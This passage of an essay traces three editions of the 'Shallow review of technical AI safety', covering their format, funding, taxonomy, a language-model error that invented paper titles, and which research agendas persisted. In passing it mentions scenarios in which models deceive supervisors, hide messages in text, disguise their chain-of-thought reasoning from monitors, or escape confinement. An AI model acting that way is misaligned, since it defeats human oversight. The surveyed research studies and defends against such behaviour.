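This makes 20 cells, and the commenter thought that almost all of them were interesting and some badly under-explored. A grid can show gaps as empty cells, while a list of live agendas omits whatever nobody is doing. But this grid would make it harder to look up an idea, because it puts training on human feedback, interpretability and evaluations under the same stage, although they work very differently and the 2023 post puts them in separate sections. It would also add governance, which Leech had left out partly to keep the post manageable.

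### A wiki or a deep review

Several readers wanted something that would last longer than a single post. One proposed a community wiki where researchers would describe their own work and everyone could help keep it current. The difficulty was deciding who had a legitimate agenda, so they suggested that researchers could instead post descriptions as comments for readers to vote on.

Another commenter preferred a large shared document or a directory of smaller ones. Researchers would be responsible for their own topics, and a maintainer would remind them to update their pages and would reassign neglected ones. The commenter also recommended organising the work by theory of change and listing a project in several places where necessary. This would have helped the reader with the unusual architecture.

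On a wiki, researchers who kept their own pages could have fixed the details of Levoso's funding or the learning-theoretic agenda's staffing directly. They would have less reason to publicise criticism of themselves, though FOCAL had done so. One commenter expected the 2023 map to be "a rare moment of clarity", partly because updating it would take a lot of effort and partly because people would now have an incentive to influence how it presented them. A wiki would spread the effort among more people, but it would also make it easier for them to influence how they were presented.

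LessWrong already had a wiki, but one commenter involved with the site said it was unclear how to get people to notice general pages. The people behind AI Plans, a site that collects agendas and criticism of them, said they had already built what others were asking for. They also ran events for writing critiques, and Soares was to be one of the judges of the next one. Leech's appendix had listed AI Plans among the earlier maps, with the comment "mostly irrelevant".

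One commenter instead proposed an openly opinionated review, whose writers would choose one view of the alignment problem and explain which assumptions each agenda needs to work under that view. The commenter thought that the field had plenty of perspectives but too little convergence, and that people often couldn't tell whether they disagreed or were using different words for the same thing. The commenter accepted that such a review would cover some agendas much more thoroughly than others and could never be the definitive survey.

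Writing an opinionated assessment of every agenda would also take a lot of time. One person had written about three such assessments of other people's agendas, and each had taken around 100 hours just to state clearly why they disagreed. At that rate, covering all 55 entries would take 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and many of the agendas would have changed before the work was finished. Ten agendas would take 1,000 hours, which a funder could plausibly pay for. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Leech, Stag and their new co-authors spent about one hour on each entry.

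## The 2024 and 2025 editions

In 2023 Leech told a commenter that he would consider a second review if someone funded it. Donors on Manifund did, and Open Philanthropy added more money. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* came out on 29 December 2024, with Stephen McAleese, David Mathers and a user called jordinne joining Leech and Stag. A third edition followed a year later.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
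|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 27 November 2023 | 29 December 2024 | 17 December 2025 |
| Funder | None | Manifund donors, Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Links, by the team's count | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Money | "Resources", measured in several ways | Publicly announced funding, 2023–4 | No collated figures |
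| Staff adjusting models by their outputs | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 500 "in some sense" |

### What changed in 2024

The first edition depended on what Leech had heard of. For the second, the team searched arXiv and machine learning conferences for work that never appears on LessWrong. They also scraped every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the US programme that a 2023 commenter had wanted included, got its own entry, which listed $18 million in grants for 2024. The team described their test for inclusion as "vibes", meaning whether work seemed relevant to them. This description is vague, but more candid than the 2023 rule, which didn't mention relevance.

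They also published the list as a spreadsheet and added three fields that describe the research itself. One gives the standard problems an agenda might help with if it succeeded. These problems come from a list of 13 by David Dalrymple (davidad), who works on the Open Agency Architecture, and include "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors".

Another field, based on a scheme by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, gives the "target case", or how hard the agenda assumes alignment will be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and it is hard for models to deceive people at the first attempt. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people without practice and hide messages in ordinary text. The pessimistic case lies between these.

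The last is the broad approach. Engineers adjust a model and look at its outputs, behavioural researchers study how inputs relate to outputs, and cognitive researchers study the algorithms inside the model. Mathematicians and philosophers supply concepts for the other three groups.

Redwood's control evaluations, for example, are labeled as targeting the worst case and one problem, the escape of a confined AI system, while training on human feedback is labeled as targeting the optimistic case. A reader who expects models to start deceiving their developers soon could use these labels to find work that would still help if that happens.

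The labels are only the team's best guesses, though, and they aren't very stable. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed five of the 13 problems that activation engineering might help with. A year later the team listed only one. The researcher behind Dovetail, a small theory project, disputed the problem the team had assigned it, the "worst-case" label and the staffing estimate of 1–10, which he replaced with two. The team accepted all three corrections.

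The team again listed Soares's comment on the Open Agency Architecture as a criticism, and a reader who had corrected this in 2023 had to correct it again. The same reader wanted another critique of this kind of work removed because it gave no reasons. The team kept the critique but added the reader's objection in a footnote.

The new funding field was meant to count only publicly announced money, which is a clearer measure than "resources". But the figure for Anthropic was $4 billion, an unknown share of which was for safety, and many other entries were marked "N/A". By 2025 the team had stopped compiling funding figures.

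They also dropped Yudkowsky's five unscored criteria, on the grounds that they had made their point and the line was clutter.

The team renamed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" because they thought a label should generally be one that the people it covers would endorse. In a footnote, they conceded a 2023 reader's point about what Paul Christiano originally meant by "prosaic alignment".

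### Does a longer list mean more progress?

One commenter told the team not to do the review, because its length would fool people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. The team thought the review was worth doing but largely accepted the warning. They called the list "an exercise in quantity" and told readers that activity is not progress and that they would have to consider whether the work helps.

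That is a fair answer, but the list gives readers limited help in following the advice. Many of the 2024 entries have no critique, and the team said they did not comment on quality.

The length of an edition isn't a good measure of activity in the field. The number of links rose from 300 in the 2024 edition to 800 in the 2025 edition, which the team attributed to both a more thorough search and growth in the field. They put that growth at around 20% a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360, so the search probably accounts for most of the increase.

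### The 2025 edition

Arb Research, Leech's organisation, produced *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter posts.

This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered them for relevance and assigned them to agendas, but it had systematic blind spots, so the team reviewed and reclassified the filtered links by hand. They also tried using AI to rebuild the taxonomy from the papers up, but the results were poor. Ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

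The team put the code and data on GitHub, including the candidate links, so anyone who thinks a paper is missing can check whether the search missed it or the team left it out. A reader of the 2024 edition had asked for a GitHub version that researchers could correct themselves. The release partly meets that request.

The edition has eight top-level groups:

- **Labs:** what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta each do about safety, with notes on other companies.
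- **Black-box safety:** understanding and controlling a model's behaviour, mostly without examining its internals.
- **White-box safety:** interpretability.
- **Safety by construction:** designs that offer some assurance about what a system will do.
- **Make AI solve it:** using AI to supervise or explain other AI.
- **Theory:** the mathematics and philosophy of agents.
- **Multi-agent first:** alignment among many AIs, people and institutions.
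- **Evals:** tests of what models can and will do.

The black-box and white-box groups replaced "control" and "understand" as the main division. The multi-agent group has six entries and partly addresses the 2023 complaint that the review neglected research on cooperation. In the labs section, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies.

The review also got a website that lets readers look up agendas by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas that address goals going wrong in unfamiliar situations, 26 that address superintelligence fooling its supervisors, and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. It lists none for the problem that a plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe might be too complex for people to understand. One 2023 commenter had wanted a grid to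 reveal gaps of this sort, but the zero is weak evidence that nobody is working on the problem, because the team had already called it largely outside the review's scope.

The target-case labels can also confuse readers. Many 2025 entries use "average", but the methods section defines only "optimistic", "pessimistic" and "worst". According to a footnote in the 2024 edition, the team replaced Ngo's "average" with "optimistic".

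### The invented titles

Someone from AE Studio complained on LessWrong about the 2025 entry for the company's "Neglected Approaches" agenda. The links to its three outputs worked, but the titles did not belong to any real papers or posts. The one listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", did not seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder containing the words "example critique". The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique and that nobody had caught it. They supplied the company's real outputs but could not tell how many other entries had the same problem.

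Another reader asked how much of the post was written by AI. A team member replied that they had written all of it themselves and pointed to their description of how they used language models. According to Arb Research, the models did one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from links, sorting papers or formatting the final text, and people closely reviewed the results.

The extraction step could have produced the false titles, since the links were real. The critique is harder to explain this way, because there was no page to extract it from. Whatever the cause, the close review failed for this entry.

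One bad entry out of about 70 doesn't show that the problem was widespread. But as in 2023, someone the entry described noticed the error, and most researchers didn't comment. Arb Research had promised to edit in corrections. It is safer to open the link before citing a paper from the list.

### Six agendas across three editions

An agenda can vanish from the list because people stopped working on it, because it has a new name, or because the team reorganised the list. Six examples show how easy it is to confuse these:

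| 2023 entry | 2024 | 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Own entry | "Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability" | Continued under a topic heading |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | "Automated Alignment Research" | No named successor at OpenAI | The team ended, but similar work continued |
| Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts | Left out, then restored | "Brainlike-AGI Safety" | Continued under a new name |
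| Open Agency Architecture | Part of "Guaranteed safe AI" | "Guaranteed-Safe AI" | Merged into a larger agenda |
| Shard theory | "(Descendents of) shard theory" | No entry | The name disappeared, but some methods continued |
| Capability evaluations | Capability and safety evaluations | One of 12 entries under "Evals" | Grew and split |

The 2024 edition listed **Timaeus**'s announced funding as $700,050, nearly five times the 2023 figure. The 2025 edition organised entries more by type of solution and less by charismatic leader, so the heading no longer named Timaeus, but the agenda's aim was almost the same as in 2023.

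**Superalignment** lost its team. The 2024 graveyard listed only "the name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'", and a reader asked whether the team itself had gone too. The reader cited press reports that OpenAI had dissolved it and that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The reader had also seen no new work from OpenAI on an automated alignment researcher. A member of the review team thought another OpenAI group was continuing relevant work, but mainly argued that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere, and the reader agreed.

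The 2025 edition suggests that the idea survived outside OpenAI. It places Leike at Anthropic, leading a team called Scalable Alignment, and lists a DeepMind team working on automated alignment research. It also has an entry for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. It lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI.

The 2024 edition left out Byrnes, although he had never stopped working on his agenda. He wants to work out which brain circuits produce people's social and moral instincts, so that developers might adapt some of them for AI. He commented that the omission was fine, since nobody can cover everything, and linked to his plans for 2025. The team restored the entry. If he hadn't commented, readers comparing the editions could have concluded that his one-person agenda had ended.

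In 2023, Leech hoped the Open Agency Architecture would merge with a separate proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, who wanted AI systems to prove that their recommended actions were safe. The 2024 edition renames the entry, combines the two summaries, and adds Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to the names.

The goal also became somewhat more modest. Nora Ammann, who commented on the 2024 draft, said the formal model might only need to specify which states of the world are unsafe, instead of everything people want. Another footnote allowed for probabilistic checks short of full formal proof. By 2025, the review had a separate entry for Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI", which would model the world without acting in it.

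Shard theory is the hardest to classify. Its supporters thought that several competing influences, or shards, might control an AI's behaviour, and asked what kinds of training would strengthen the human-friendly ones. By 2024 it was "more of an empirical ML agenda", and its outputs included gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. The 2025 edition lists gradient routing under methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. The technique doesn't depend on shard theory, and it seems to have remained useful after the theory stopped being a separate agenda.

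Capability evaluations grew from about 63 staff in 2023, when they had one entry, to an estimated total of more than 100 in 2024. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 183 papers across 12 entries, including 57 on attacking models to find weaknesses and 34 on capability evaluations. Part of the increase comes from regrouping, because the 2023 edition had separate entries for some of this work. The summary in all three editions includes the caveat that testers try only a small sample of the things a model might do. Either the methods had not improved enough to remove the caveat, or the summary had not been updated.

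### Will the agendas have changed completely by 2028?

In a footnote to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, Leech said he would see whether the live agendas turned over completely again by 2028, and suspected that "a couple will still be around, this time."

Two years later, a couple looked too low. People were still pursuing much the same aim in five of the six agendas above. Mild optimisation, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and John Wentworth's natural abstractions also had entries in all three editions. Debate, which Leech and Stag had put in the 2023 graveyard as a renamed idea, had its own live entry again in 2025, with six outputs.

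Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight also came back in a different form. The 2024 edition listed it among the agendas with no public output that year. The 2025 edition listed 17 outputs and researchers from several organisations under "Chain of thought monitoring". According to the 2025 entry, monitoring works only if training pressure doesn't teach models to disguise their reasoning. The penalties in Anthropic's original proposal could teach them to do so.

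Some projects did disappear from the live entries, including Rubi Hudson's work on performative prediction, which was gone by 2024. Cyborgism and a proposal to have an AI work out its own formal objective had entries in 2024 but not in 2025. Most of the projects that disappeared were small, but size alone doesn't explain the losses, since Byrnes's solo work and Kosoy's agenda, which had only two or three people, remained.

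The comparison is probably biased towards survival, because each new edition started from the previous year's list. An old agenda needed only some public output to stay, whereas the team had to notice a new one before they could add it. But starting from the old list also makes it less likely that the team overlooked the agendas that disappeared.

By 2025, a newcomer who relied on the 2023 edition would also have missed a lot of current work. There were 17 outputs in a new agenda on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more generally. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes another new agenda, for researchers who apply lightweight tools to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. It had three outputs, against 33 for the older reverse-engineering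 approach. Complete turnover of agendas by 2028 still looks unlikely.

The team expect the list to eventually become too big to compile by hand, even with help from language models. After the 2025 edition came out, one of them told a commenter that they were thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual" once they had recovered. As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a real-time version or a 2026 edition. An annual edition wouldn't be late yet, since the last two came out in the second half of December.
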